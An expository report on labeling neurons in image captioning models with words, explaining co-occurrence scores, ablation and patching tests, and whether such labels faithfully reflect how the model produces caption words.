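# Linking neurons to words in image captioning models, and whether the links are faithful

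## Captioning models, their neurons, and what a faithful word label means

Image captioning is the task of producing a sentence that describes a picture. Today's captioning programs are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training on captioned pictures. A neuron is one unit in such a network, and its activation is the single number it holds for a given image at a given step of the caption. Some captioners keep their internal state as a stack of two-dimensional maps. In those, the counterpart of a neuron is a whole map, called a channel.

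Researchers who study image captioning models often label neurons with words. If a neuron's activation is unusually high whenever "dog" appears in the caption, they call it "the dog neuron". Such a label could help someone find out why a model wrote "dog" under a picture of a wolf, or prevent the mistake by adjusting that neuron, but only if the neuron helps the model produce the word. High activation alone doesn't show that it does.

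### Two routes from a picture to a sentence

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes the older design in full. An image encoder, which is a convolutional network already trained to classify objects, turns a photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers. The list goes to a decoder, a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, which takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. The decoder receives the list only once, before any words. It then receives a special start word and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the most probable word might be "a". The decoder takes "a" as its next input and returns new probabilities, with "dog" near the top if all goes well. This repeats until the decoder produces a special stop word.

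The LSTM's memory is a row of cells with three gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1. One gate scales the old memory, another scales the new input, and the third scales what passes from the memory to the output. The decoder receives the photograph only once, so whatever it retains about the dog is stored in these cells, mixed with information about the words so far. Vinyals and colleagues tried feeding the image in at every step and got worse results, because the network overfitted to noise in the picture.

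*Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2018) compares four other arrangements, including a "merge" model that keeps the picture out of the recurrent network and joins the image features to the decoder's state just before the output layer. This affects the search for word neurons because some of the units next to the output in a merge model hold only image information, whereas every decoder neuron in the *Show and Tell* design can reflect both picture and text.

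The newer design has three parts, which *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) abbreviates as "ViT–MLP–LLM". A vision encoder produces a separate list of numbers for each small patch of the photograph. A projector, usually a small network of two or three layers, converts each list into the format that a language model uses for words and word pieces (tokens). The language model, a transformer, then processes the converted patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). Its attention mechanism can draw on the patches again at each new word. "Neuron" here usually means a unit in one of the transformer's feed-forward blocks. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function, such as setting negative results to zero, to get its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that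 activation and adds the result to the model's running state.

Developers often train these parts at different times. *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the projector, on image captions, and a second stage that trains the projector and the language model together on conversations about images. *LatentLens* (2026) trains only the projector, on captions that average 167 words, and keeps the encoder and the language model frozen. Lee and colleagues trained a projector of 50 million parameters in front of a frozen language model of 743 billion, though they used questions and answers instead of captions. When the language model started out as text-only and stays frozen, any "dog neuron" inside it got its weights from text alone. If it responds to the photograph, it does so because the projector has learned to convert dog patches into inputs that activate this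 existing neuron.

### Next-word training

Both designs learn by predicting the next word of an existing caption. Given the photograph and the human-written caption "a dog lies on the grass", the model receives the image and "a" and has to predict "dog", then receives the image and "a dog" and has to predict "lies", and so on to the stop word. In the notation of Vinyals and colleagues, the probability of a caption S for an image I splits into a chain:

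log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The training loss is the negative of this sum. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, that step adds about 0.7 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The loss has no term that rewards having one neuron per word, or having neurons that a person could label.

During training, the earlier words come from the human caption, while during generation they come from the model's own output. So a statement like "the neuron is active when 'dog' appears" is incomplete unless it specifies whether 'dog' appears in the human caption or the model's.

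The formula conditions every word on the image and on all the words before it, but their relative influence changes along the sentence. The choice between "dog" and "bus" after "a" depends on the image, whereas the words "a dog lies on the" already make "grass", "floor" and "couch" more likely. This tendency to produce a word because of the preceding words is called the language prior. Tanti and colleagues measured both influences in their recurrent captioners by computing how strongly the next word's probability responds to small changes in the image features and in the previous word. In nine-word captions, the image's influence peaked at the second and last words, which are mostly nouns. The last word was a noun more often than the second (89 percent of the time against 77), yet the image influenced it less. The previous word had roughly ten times the influence of the image, but this comparison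 is imprecise because image features and word vectors are not on a common scale.

Larger models still depend heavily on the image. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that removing the image patches at an early layer badly harms captions, more than it harms single-token answers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) tested removing the attention heads that contribute most to vision. An automatic judge accepted 83 percent of captions from the intact model and 66 percent after 20 of these heads were removed. With 50 removed, the captions relied heavily on generic phrasing.

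However, the text a model has already written can partly replace the image as a source of information. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) found this in question answering. Cutting off access to the image reduced accuracy much more before the model had written down the colours it needed than afterwards. If captioning works the same way, the fourth "dog" in a 167-word caption may depend more on the first three than on the photograph. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check this for each word in a caption. They reveal the image region by region and track the word's probability. If the probability barely changes, the word rests on the language prior. They advise against comparing only the probabilities with and without the image, because the probability can rise and then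 fall again as more regions appear.

### How a neuron adds to a word's score

Before a captioner has probabilities it has logits, one raw score for each candidate word. *Beyond Self-Attention* (2026), which describes a transformer captioner, gives the usual recipe: multiply the final hidden state by a matrix of output weights and add a bias. For a single word that comes to

logit(dog) = h₁·w₁ + h₂·w₂ + … + hₙ·wₙ + b

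where h₁ to hₙ are the activations that feed the output layer, w₁ to wₙ are their weights to "dog", and b is the bias. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

This is the one place where a neuron's contribution to a word is exact and easy to calculate, as its activation times its output weight to that word. A neuron with activation 2.0 and a weight of 0.8 to "dog" adds 1.6 to the logit. If its weight to "cat" is zero, it multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by e to the power 1.6, or about five. If its weight to "cat" is also 0.8, those odds don't change, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. So a positive weight to "dog" means little unless it is compared with the weights to rival words. Activations in an LSTM can also be negative. An activation of −2.0 with a weight of −0.8 adds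 the same 1.6, but a search that considers only high activations will miss that neuron.

Later layers transform the signal from neurons further back before it reaches the output, so these neurons' effect on a word's logit has to be estimated. An attribution is such an estimate, made from gradients or weights. Ignoring the later layers can change the result considerably. Lee and colleagues examined how their 743-billion-parameter model processed a picture of a dog on grass. When they applied the output weights directly to the internal state at each layer, "dog" became the top-scoring word on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. When they accounted for the effect of the remaining layers, "dog" was the top-scoring word from layer 12 of 78.

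### Three claims inside "this is the dog neuron"

People who call a neuron the "dog neuron" may mean that dogs in the image make it fire, that its firing raises the logit of "dog", or that the model depends on it to produce "dog". One of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Whether dogs make the neuron fire is a question about its input. A natural first step is to record activations over many images and count how often high values occur together with the word "dog". This count can mislead because photographs of dogs also tend to contain leashes and lawns, and a decoder neuron may be responding to the preceding words "walking his" rather than to the picture. A convincing test swaps the dog for a cat while keeping the lawn and the caption so far the same. Even a perfect result would not show how the neuron affects the output.

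If a neuron feeds the output layer, its weights show whether firing raises the logit of "dog". For other neurons, the evidence comes from attribution or from an intervention such as amplification, which means raising the activation and checking whether "dog" becomes more likely than other words. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) switched off a group of neurons in LLaVA-1.5, a captioner of the newer design, and the logits of "boats", "dock" and "lake" fell. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers one image and a whole group of neurons, so it doesn't support a label for any single neuron. A neuron can pass this test and fail the previous one by promoting a word without detecting the object. For example, it might fire after "a man walking his" and raise the logit of "dog" even when the picture shows an empty street.

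Testing whether the word "dog" depends on a neuron requires ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with something uninformative (zero, its mean, or its value on another input), running the model again, and checking whether "dog" disappears from the caption. A drop in the word's logit isn't enough. If "dog" has a logit of 9.0 and "puppy" has 6.5, removing a contribution of 1.6 leaves "dog" at 7.4 and the caption unchanged. The experiment also needs control neurons that match the target neurons in number, layer and activity but have no link to the word, because ablation can remove "dog" by damaging the model generally.

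Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a ladder from the causal-inference literature to match claims to the evidence they need. Observations support claims of association, and interventions support claims about what happens when someone changes a component under the conditions tested. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. They place automatic neuron descriptions on the bottom rung, because predicting when a unit activates does not confirm that the unit has a causal role.

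The most direct test of how often this matters in practice comes from a text-only model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampling 300 from those with the highest scores. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the text the descriptions covered, and only half of the text that activated them matched the description. The researchers also intervened on the neurons. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" correctly, so if certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they take for "2000" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this sort, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens did much better, so the result doesn't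 count against observation as such. But it took hundreds of these neurons together, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

### Necessary and sufficient

A neuron can be sufficient for a caption word, necessary for it, or both. For example, one photograph might show a dog on grass and another a cat on the same grass. If copying the neuron's activation from the model's run on the dog photograph into its run on the cat photograph makes the caption say "dog", the neuron is sufficient for the word on this pair. If copying the activation in the other direction removes "dog" from the dog photograph's caption, the neuron is necessary on this pair. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other.

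For example, suppose two neurons each add 2 to the lead of "dog" over "cat" when they are on, and nothing when they are off. Both are on for the dog photograph and off for the cat photograph.

| Lead of "dog" over "cat" | Starting lead of −1 | Starting lead of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph, both on | +3: "dog" | +1: "dog" |
| Dog photograph, one switched off | +1: still "dog" | −1: "cat" |
| Cat photograph, both off | −1: "cat" | −3: "cat" |
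| Cat photograph, one switched on | +1: "dog" | −1: still "cat" |

With a starting lead of −1, either neuron is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. An experimenter who ran only ablations would therefore dismiss both. With a starting lead of −3, both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the two effects depend on different quantities. Copying an activation from one input to another transfers only the difference between the two, while removing a component takes away its whole contribution. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.0 on the cat photograph and 5.1 on the dog photograph, and its output weight to "dog" is 0.8. Setting the neuron to zero on the dog photograph lowers the "dog" logit by about 4.1, which looks like strong dependence, but copying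 its activation between the photographs changes the logit by only 0.08. The neuron raises the "dog" logit on every picture and hardly distinguishes dogs from cats.

### What "faithful" means

Much of the literature on neuron labels uses "faithful" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) ask whether a label captures a neuron's "underlying function", but they define this mathematically as high similarity between the label and the neuron's activations. They work with image classifiers, and their motivating example is a chest X-ray model with a supposed "lung opacity" neuron that really responds to hospital markings. Their method is built to catch that kind of error, but it would not reveal whether the model uses the neuron to predict pneumonia. *Mechanistic understanding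 and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) counts a label as more faithful when synthetic pictures of the concept activate the neuron strongly. *NeuronScope* (2026), which studies text-only models, scores faithfulness as the correlation between predicted and actual activations. These are all reasonable things to measure, but none of them involves the model's output.

In this report, a label that does well on such measures is said to fit the activations. An association is any link between a neuron and a word, however it was found. An association is faithful if the neuron takes part in producing the word as the label claims. For "dog", the dog in the picture has to drive the activation, and the activation has to raise the score of "dog" relative to other candidate words when the model produces the word. The neuron doesn't have to be necessary, or sufficient by itself. Each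 neuron in the table would have a faithful association under both starting leads, while a "dog" label on a neuron that fires on every dog but has no influence on the caption would only fit the activations.

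## Counting how often a neuron and a word occur together

The easiest way to label a neuron is to run the captioner on many pictures and see which words tend to appear in the caption when the neuron's activation is high. This requires only the activations and the text. A neuron and a word co-occur when high activation and the word appear in the same image-caption pair, or at the same step of the caption. Turning these co-occurrences into a label involves several choices, and different reasonable choices can give the same neuron different labels.

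### From activations to counts

In the older *Show and Tell* design, a neuron at the end of the image encoder has one activation per picture, so the experimenter can only check whether "dog" appears anywhere in the caption. A decoder neuron has a new activation at every step. The experimenter can reduce these to one value per caption, such as the maximum, or treat each step separately and count a match for "dog" only if the neuron's activation is high at the step where "dog" occurs. Whole-caption counting is simpler, but it counts every word in the caption equally, so a neuron whose activation is high only at "grass" also gets a match for "dog" whenever a caption mentions both.

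Counting by step avoids this, provided the experimenter matches "dog" to the right step. In "a dog lies on the grass", the decoder produces "dog" while its input is "a", and "dog" becomes the input one step later. A neuron whose activation is high while the input is "a" could have helped produce "dog". If its activation is high only while the input is "dog", it could not have helped produce that word and may just be reacting to a word already in the caption. An alignment error of one step would confuse these two cases.

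The count also depends on whether the experimenter uses generated or human-written captions. If the model writes "dog" under a photograph of a wolf and the neuron's activation is high, the photograph counts in favour of the "dog" label with the generated caption, but against it with a human-written caption that says "wolf".

The experimenter then needs a threshold for "high" activation. A common choice is a percentile of the neuron's own activations, such as its top 1 or 5 percent, because one neuron may range up to 0.3 and another up to 40. Each caption (or step) falls into one of four groups: the neuron is high and the word is present, the neuron is high and the word is absent, the neuron is not high and the word is present, or the neuron is not high and the word is absent. Most scores are computed from these four counts. Some instead correlate the raw activations with the word's presence,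 without a threshold, and work on recurrent captioners has compared a channel's activations before and after a word.

### Finished weights and changing weights

An experimenter can count how often a neuron and a word occur together by running the trained model over the training set once more. Counting during training would avoid this extra pass, since training computes all the activations anyway, but the weights change after every batch, so the early counts would come from different weights than the finished model's.

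Suppose training makes ten passes over the same captions. In each of the first six passes, a neuron is high on 70 captions with "horse" and none with "dog". Then its weights drift, and in each of the last four passes it is high on 80 captions with "dog" and none with "horse". The running totals are 420 for "horse" and 320 for "dog", so the neuron is labeled "horse", although in the finished model it is no longer high on captions with that word. The threshold has the same problem, since an activation of 2.0 might be in the neuron's top 1 percent on the first pass and ordinary on the tenth.

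Restarting the count for the last pass reduces the error, and a separate pass with frozen weights removes it. Counts taken during training are still useful for finding out when a neuron acquired an association, or whether an extra loss term is imposing one.

Even with finished weights, a neuron may match the words of the training captions better than those of new captions, because the model learned from the training captions. Testing whether a label holds for new captions requires pictures that played no part in training the model or choosing the label.

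### Three scores and three different labels

Suppose that an experimenter has 1,000 captions and that a neuron is high on 100 of them. The counts for three candidate words might look like this:

| Word | Captions with the word | Neuron also high | Conditional frequency | Pointwise mutual information | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 980 | 99 | **0.99** | 0.01 bits | 0.10 |
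| "dog" | 120 | 80 | 0.80 | 2.74 bits | **0.57** |
| "frisbee" | 20 | 18 | 0.18 | **3.17 bits** | 0.18 |

Conditional frequency is the share of the neuron's high captions that contain the word. "A" ranks first, appearing in 99 of the 100 high captions, but this means very little because 98 percent of all captions contain "a".

Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing the joint frequency with what chance would produce if the neuron and the word were unrelated:

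PMI = log₂ [ P(word and high) / (P(word) × P(high)) ]

For "dog" the ratio is 0.080 / (0.120 × 0.100), or 6.7, which is 2.74 bits. For "frisbee" it is 0.018 / (0.020 × 0.100), or 9, which is 3.17 bits. The score for "a" drops to almost zero, as it should. But P(high) is the same for every word, so for a single neuron this formula ranks words only by the share of their captions on which the neuron is high. That share is 18 out of 20 for "frisbee" and 80 out of 120 for "dog". The 82 high captions without "frisbee" don't affect the ranking. Even a misspelling that occurs once in the collection, in a caption where the neuron is high, scores 3.32 bits, more than either word.

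Intersection over union divides the number of captions where the neuron is high and the word appears by the number where at least one of these is true. "Dog" scores 80 / (100 + 120 − 80), or 0.57. "A" scores low because it appears in 881 captions where the neuron is not high, and "frisbee" because it is missing from 82 captions where the neuron is high. The measure therefore penalises words that are too general or too specific. "Dog" scores highest of the three, even though it is missing from 20 captions where the neuron is high and appears in 40 where the neuron is not.

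But this result depends on the threshold. If the experimenter counts only the top 1 percent of activations as high, just 10 captions qualify. Suppose all 10 show dogs catching frisbees. The overlap is then 10 / 120 for "dog", or 0.08, and 10 / 20 for "frisbee", or 0.50. The same neuron is now labeled "frisbee", because overlap tends to be highest for words about as common as the high activations.

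### Two earlier uses of co-occurrence

In *Learning Temporal Dynamics from Cycles in Narrated Video*, Epstein, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested every possible pair of neuron and word. Their model learns from narrated recipe videos to match frames with speech and to predict later and earlier moments, but it does not write captions. After training, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activation of each neuron in the model's 512-number image representation and the presence of each vocabulary word in the accompanying narration. Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the activations, so it needs no threshold. Their examples from among the most correlated pairs are "flour" (0.172), "dough" (0.164), "mix" (0.155), "cut" (0.150), "chocolate" (0.147) and "boil" (0.131). They illustrated each neuron with images drawn at random from its top 0.01 percent of activations, without looking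 at the narration. This is a fair way to select images for a label, though they chose which six pairs to show.

These low correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how common the words are. Even a neuron that ranks every clip with a word above every clip without it has a Spearman correlation of only √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the share of clips with the word. For a word in 1 percent of clips, that is 0.17. The "flour" neuron could therefore be close to perfect if "flour" is rare, or mediocre if it is common.

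When so many pairs are tested, some will also score high by chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would give about five million pairs. If none of them were really related, the best pair would still reach a correlation of roughly 0.16 in a test on 1,000 clips. With 17,000 clips, about the number of videos in Epstein and colleagues' test set, it would reach only about 0.04. A correlation of 0.17 would therefore be weak evidence of a link in the smaller test and much stronger evidence in the larger one.

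Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used mutual information to describe neurons with short phrases instead of single words. They applied their method, MILAN, to image classifiers, image generators and a self-supervised vision model. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and masks out everything except the regions where its activation is above its 99th percentile. It then searches for a description that is probable given these regions but not probable for neurons in general. A captioning network estimates how likely a person is to describe the regions with a given phrase, and a language model estimates how likely the phrase is for any neuron. Both models were trained on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people describing each neuron.

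Plain mutual information caused trouble here, because it penalises common words and a fluent phrase needs words like "the". The solution was to weaken the penalty:

score = log P(description | regions) − λ log P(description)

with λ set to 0.2. Applied to the dog-and-frisbee counts, this formula is a sliding scale. With λ at 0 it ranks words by conditional frequency and "a" wins. With λ at 1 it is ordinary mutual information and "frisbee" wins. "Dog" comes first for any λ between about 0.10 and 0.83, so the right label here depends on a sensible setting, and nothing in the counts themselves tells the experimenter what that setting is.

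On four classifiers that MILAN had not trained on, its phrases agreed with human descriptions better (0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity) than phrases chosen without the penalty (0.27 to 0.34). They also did better than labels from Network Dissection (0.21 to 0.25), an older method that compares a neuron's active regions with image regions labeled with object names. Hernandez and colleagues call this a sanity check, not direct evidence that the method is reliable. For a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN's description included only the dog faces, and it described some brass instruments as noodle dishes. The human descriptions were also based only on the neurons' top images, so agreement with them doesn't show whether a "grass" neuron responds to most other grass.

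### Predicting activations in LLaVA

If a label fits a neuron's activations, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict them on new inputs. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) turned this into an automatic test for LLaVA 1.5, the captioner of the newer design mentioned above. LLaVA's language model has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each, or 352,256 neurons. The researchers recorded every neuron's activation on each image patch and text token in 23,000 pairs of images and detailed descriptions from the model's training data. They rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0. For each neuron, they kept the 50 samples with the highest activations.

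The first step was to find what kind of input each neuron responds to. A neuron counts as responding to the image in a sample if more than four patches have activations above 2, and to the text if more than two tokens have activations above 3. The shares of its 50 samples in which it responds to only the image, only the text, both or neither give the probabilities that it is a visual, text, multi-modal or unknown neuron. In LLaVA, about 14.2 percent of neurons had a probability above 80 percent of being text neurons, compared with 5.4 percent for visual, 5.5 percent for multi-modal and 5.7 percent for unknown neurons. In a second model, InternVL 2.5, the proportions were 5.6 percent text, 8.6 percent visual, 3.5 percent multi-modal and 12.8 percent unknown. About seven in ten neurons in each model therefore had no clear kind. In both models, the clearest visual and text neurons were mostly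 in early and middle layers, and the clearest multi-modal ones were more common in late layers.

Of the neurons discussed here, the multi-modal neurons come closest to a "dog neuron". One activated strongly on patches showing doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts", which LLaVA splits into "d", "ough", "n" and "uts". Another activated strongly on zebras and on "walking", "running" and "standing". These matches between picture and text are striking, but a transformer computes the activation at a token's position after receiving that token, so high activation on "uts" can't have helped produce that occurrence of "doughnuts".

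To label a neuron, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o five of its top samples, those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. For text, GPT-4o received each token with its activation. For images, it received the picture with strongly activated patches made more transparent, because it could not read LLaVA's patches directly. From five unmodified pictures of indoor scenes, GPT-4o produced the label "things related to indoor settings or rooms", but with the activations marked, it produced "things related to lamps".

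A simulator then had to predict the activations from the label alone. GPT-4o did this for text by assigning each token a number from 0 to 10. It was poor at locating things in pictures, so for images the researchers used Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names. Every patch inside the outline got a predicted activation of 1 and every other patch got 0. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations on five other samples, those ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, with the image and text scores averaged for multi-modal neurons. As a comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o write labels from five random samples. The averages below cover 800 neurons of each kind, all chosen from neurons with a clear kind:

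| Kind of neuron | LLaVA, labels from top samples | LLaVA, labels from random samples | InternVL, labels from top samples | InternVL, labels from random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multi-modal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

These correlations are weak. Even for text neurons, a linear prediction from the simulated activations would account for about 6 percent of the variation (0.240 squared). Xu and colleagues cite examples to describe the labels as accurate, but their examples for visual neurons score between 0.31 and 0.66, two to four times the average. When GPT-4o labeled visual neurons from random samples instead of their top images, the labels scored almost as well (0.140 against 0.160), which suggests that most of the visual score has little to do with what activates the neuron most strongly.

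The simulator probably causes some of the shortfall, because an outline of zeros and ones can't reproduce activations that vary from patch to patch, even if the label is right. Some of it comes from neurons that respond to unrelated things, like one that was high on both doughnuts and carrots. A short label for such a neuron is bound to be incomplete. However, the test is easier than it looks, because the scoring samples all come from the neuron's own top 20. The patches without a lamp provide some negative cases, but the test would never include a picture that contains a lamp and gets no response from the "lamp" neuron.

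Xu and colleagues also removed the neurons most likely to be unknown and measured accuracy on questions about images. Removing 14.6 percent of all neurons this way lowered accuracy from 65.6 to 58.9 percent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 percent. The unknown neurons therefore contribute less than average to the model's answers, but a neuron can still contribute without ever being active enough to get a label.

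### Scores that miss bad labels

A low score may mean a bad label or a bad simulator, and a high one may mean only that high scores are easy to get. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined the scores themselves. They wrote 18 evaluation measures as functions of the same two lists, which record the neuron's activation on each input and whether the concept is present in that input. They then corrupted the second list to see whether the score fell noticeably.

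In the missing-labels test they deleted half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the extra-labels test they added labels at random until there were twice as many, which imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a dog neuron. The effect on "dog" in the earlier example is easy to work out:

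| Score for "dog" | Original labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional frequency | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 2.74 bits | 2.74 bits | 1.79 bits |
| Intersection over union | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Conditional frequency rises when 120 captions without a dog receive the label "dog", because a few of them are high captions. Mutual information doesn't change when half of the dog captions lose their label. Only overlap falls in both cases.

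Oikarinen and colleagues ran the two tests on image and text-only models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version. Five measures passed: intersection over union, the closely related F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. MILAN's weighted mutual information passed with some settings and failed with others. Conditional frequency, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall and Yan and colleagues call precision, fell in 0 percent of cases when the labels doubled. This is a serious problem for the field, because showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits amounts to measuring conditional frequency.

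Spearman correlation, which Epstein and colleagues used, failed both tests because it gives differences in rank among the many inputs with low activations as much weight as the difference between low and high activations. The researchers also tried the measures on neurons whose concept they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and checked whether correct labels scored above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, Pearson correlation reached 0.88 and Spearman correlation 0.09. The gap is large, but output neurons may behave differently from hidden ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over to neurons deep inside a captioner.

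Even Pearson correlation fails when the sample is poorly chosen. When half of the inputs came from the neuron's top activations and half were random, it passed the extra-labels test for only 60 percent of neurons, and on the neurons with known concepts it dropped from 0.88 to 0.66. In the audit of GPT-2 XL by Huang and colleagues described earlier, descriptions with very high scores matched the neurons poorly. Those scores came from this kind of sample, which Oikarinen and colleagues think explains the mismatch. Xu and colleagues took all their scoring samples from the top activations, so their correlations are open to a similar objection.

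Most failures involved neurons that were rarely active. On simulated neurons that were active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every measure except conditional frequency passed the extra-labels test. As activity became rarer, measures such as accuracy stopped changing when the labels were damaged, because inputs with neither the concept nor a high activation vastly outnumbered the rest. Most words are rare in captions, so this is the normal situation for word labels. In the frisbee example, a label that applies to no caption would match the neuron's activity 90 percent of the time.

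Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Their framework covers only the step from the input to the neuron's activation. They consider the step from the activation to the model's output equally important, and say that leaving it out is perhaps the framework's biggest limitation.

### Whether another sample would give the same label

All these scores come from a limited set of images, and another set might have produced a different label. Yan and colleagues provide guarantees against this. They call a label "faithful" if it fits the neuron's activations, and the guarantees concern whether that fit holds for the whole population of images from which the sample came.

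They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches given human labels, while a labelling method looks for a human label that matches a given neuron. Both pick the best candidate on a limited sample, and both can be fooled by a candidate that did well by luck. The standard protection is a margin of error that holds for all candidates at once. For intersection over union, with n inputs on which the neuron is high or the concept is present, the margin is

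r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate labels and δ is the accepted probability of being wrong. The true similarity of the winning label is then at most two such margins below that of the best candidate.

For the dog neuron, with only three candidate words and a 5 percent risk of error, the margin is 0.13 for "dog" (n = 140) and 0.15 for "frisbee" (n = 102). The true overlap is at least 0.44 for "dog" and at most 0.33 for "frisbee", so "dog" is ahead. With 1,000 candidate words, the margins grow to 0.19 and 0.23. "Dog" could then be as low as 0.38 and "frisbee" as high as 0.40, so the bound no longer guarantees that "dog" is ahead. Ten times as many captions in the same proportions would restore the guarantee. The bound is cautious and real errors will usually be smaller, but it shows how much searching a large vocabulary widens the margins when the sample is small.

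In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts, and accuracy converged fastest. Fast convergence alone is not a good reason to choose a measure, because accuracy also failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests and hardly distinguishes good labels from bad ones. For a concept present in 1 image out of 1,000, the measures that depend on how many images contain the concept had much larger errors than overlap did. The guarantees also assume that the sample and the new images come from the same source, so they don't apply when a label obtained on holiday photographs is used on X-rays.

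To measure stability directly, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the original images, with repetition, and ran the labelling method on each. They did this for neurons in three image classifiers, using Network Dissection and a newer method called CLIP-Dissect, which gets its labels from a model trained to match images with text. The table gives the average share of samples that produced a neuron's most frequent label:

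| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

On ConvNeXt, a neuron's most common label from Network Dissection appeared in just over a quarter of the samples, and it took about seven labels on average to cover 90 percent of them. On the ViT, one or two labels were enough. So the same method can be dependable on one network and close to arbitrary on another, and it would be worth getting comparable figures for captioning models before trusting a list of word neurons. This need not take much computation, because the activations only have to be computed once. For CLIP-Dissect, the 100 repetitions added about 30 percent to the running time.

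Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until they account for, say, 95 of the 100 samples. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right label, but only if the right label is among the candidates and beats all others by a fixed margin in the full population. A neuron for doughnuts and carrots may not have a right label in that sense. Stability also doesn't make up for a poor choice of score. If the experimenter resampled the 1,000 captions in the earlier example, overlap would give "dog" almost every time, and mutual information would rank "frisbee" above "dog" in about 99 of 100 samples.

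## How a neuron can track a word without producing it

Co-occurrence scores depend only on a neuron's activations and the caption text. Two neurons with the same activations therefore get the same scores and label, even if only one of them affects the caption.

### Same activations, different effects

Suppose a simple captioner chooses between "dog" and one rival word. The rival's logit is always 1, and the captioner writes "dog" when the logit of "dog" is higher. Neurons A and B feed the output layer, and both have an activation of 1 on every photograph of a dog and 0 on every other photograph. A's output weight to "dog" is 2 and B's is 0. On a dog photograph, A adds 2 to the logit of "dog" and B adds nothing, so the logit is 2 and the captioner writes "dog".

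Both neurons match the word perfectly. Their activations never differ, so they get identical values on every co-occurrence score, at every threshold and on any number of photographs. But removing A lowers the logit of "dog" to 0 and makes the captioner write the rival word, whereas removing B changes nothing.

Now add neuron C, a copy of A with the same activations and the same output weight of 2. The table gives the logit of "dog" on a dog photograph and the word that the captioner writes:

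| Neurons removed | Captioner with A and B | Captioner with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2: "dog" | 4: "dog" |
| A | 0: rival word | 2: "dog" |
| B | 2: "dog" | 4: "dog" |
| C | (no C) | 2: "dog" |
| A and C | (no C) | 0: rival word |

With C present, removing A alone has no more effect on the caption than removing B alone, although A supplies half of the logit. So the model may still use a neuron even if removing it alone leaves the caption unchanged. Here A's contribution is still visible in the logit, which falls from 4 to 2 when A is removed. In a real network the drop can be smaller, since later layers may compensate for the missing neuron. Testing every pair of neurons is impractical, because the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA 1.5's language model form about 62 billion pairs. An experimenter therefore needs some reason to suspect that particular neurons are redundant,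 such as similar activations and similar output weights.

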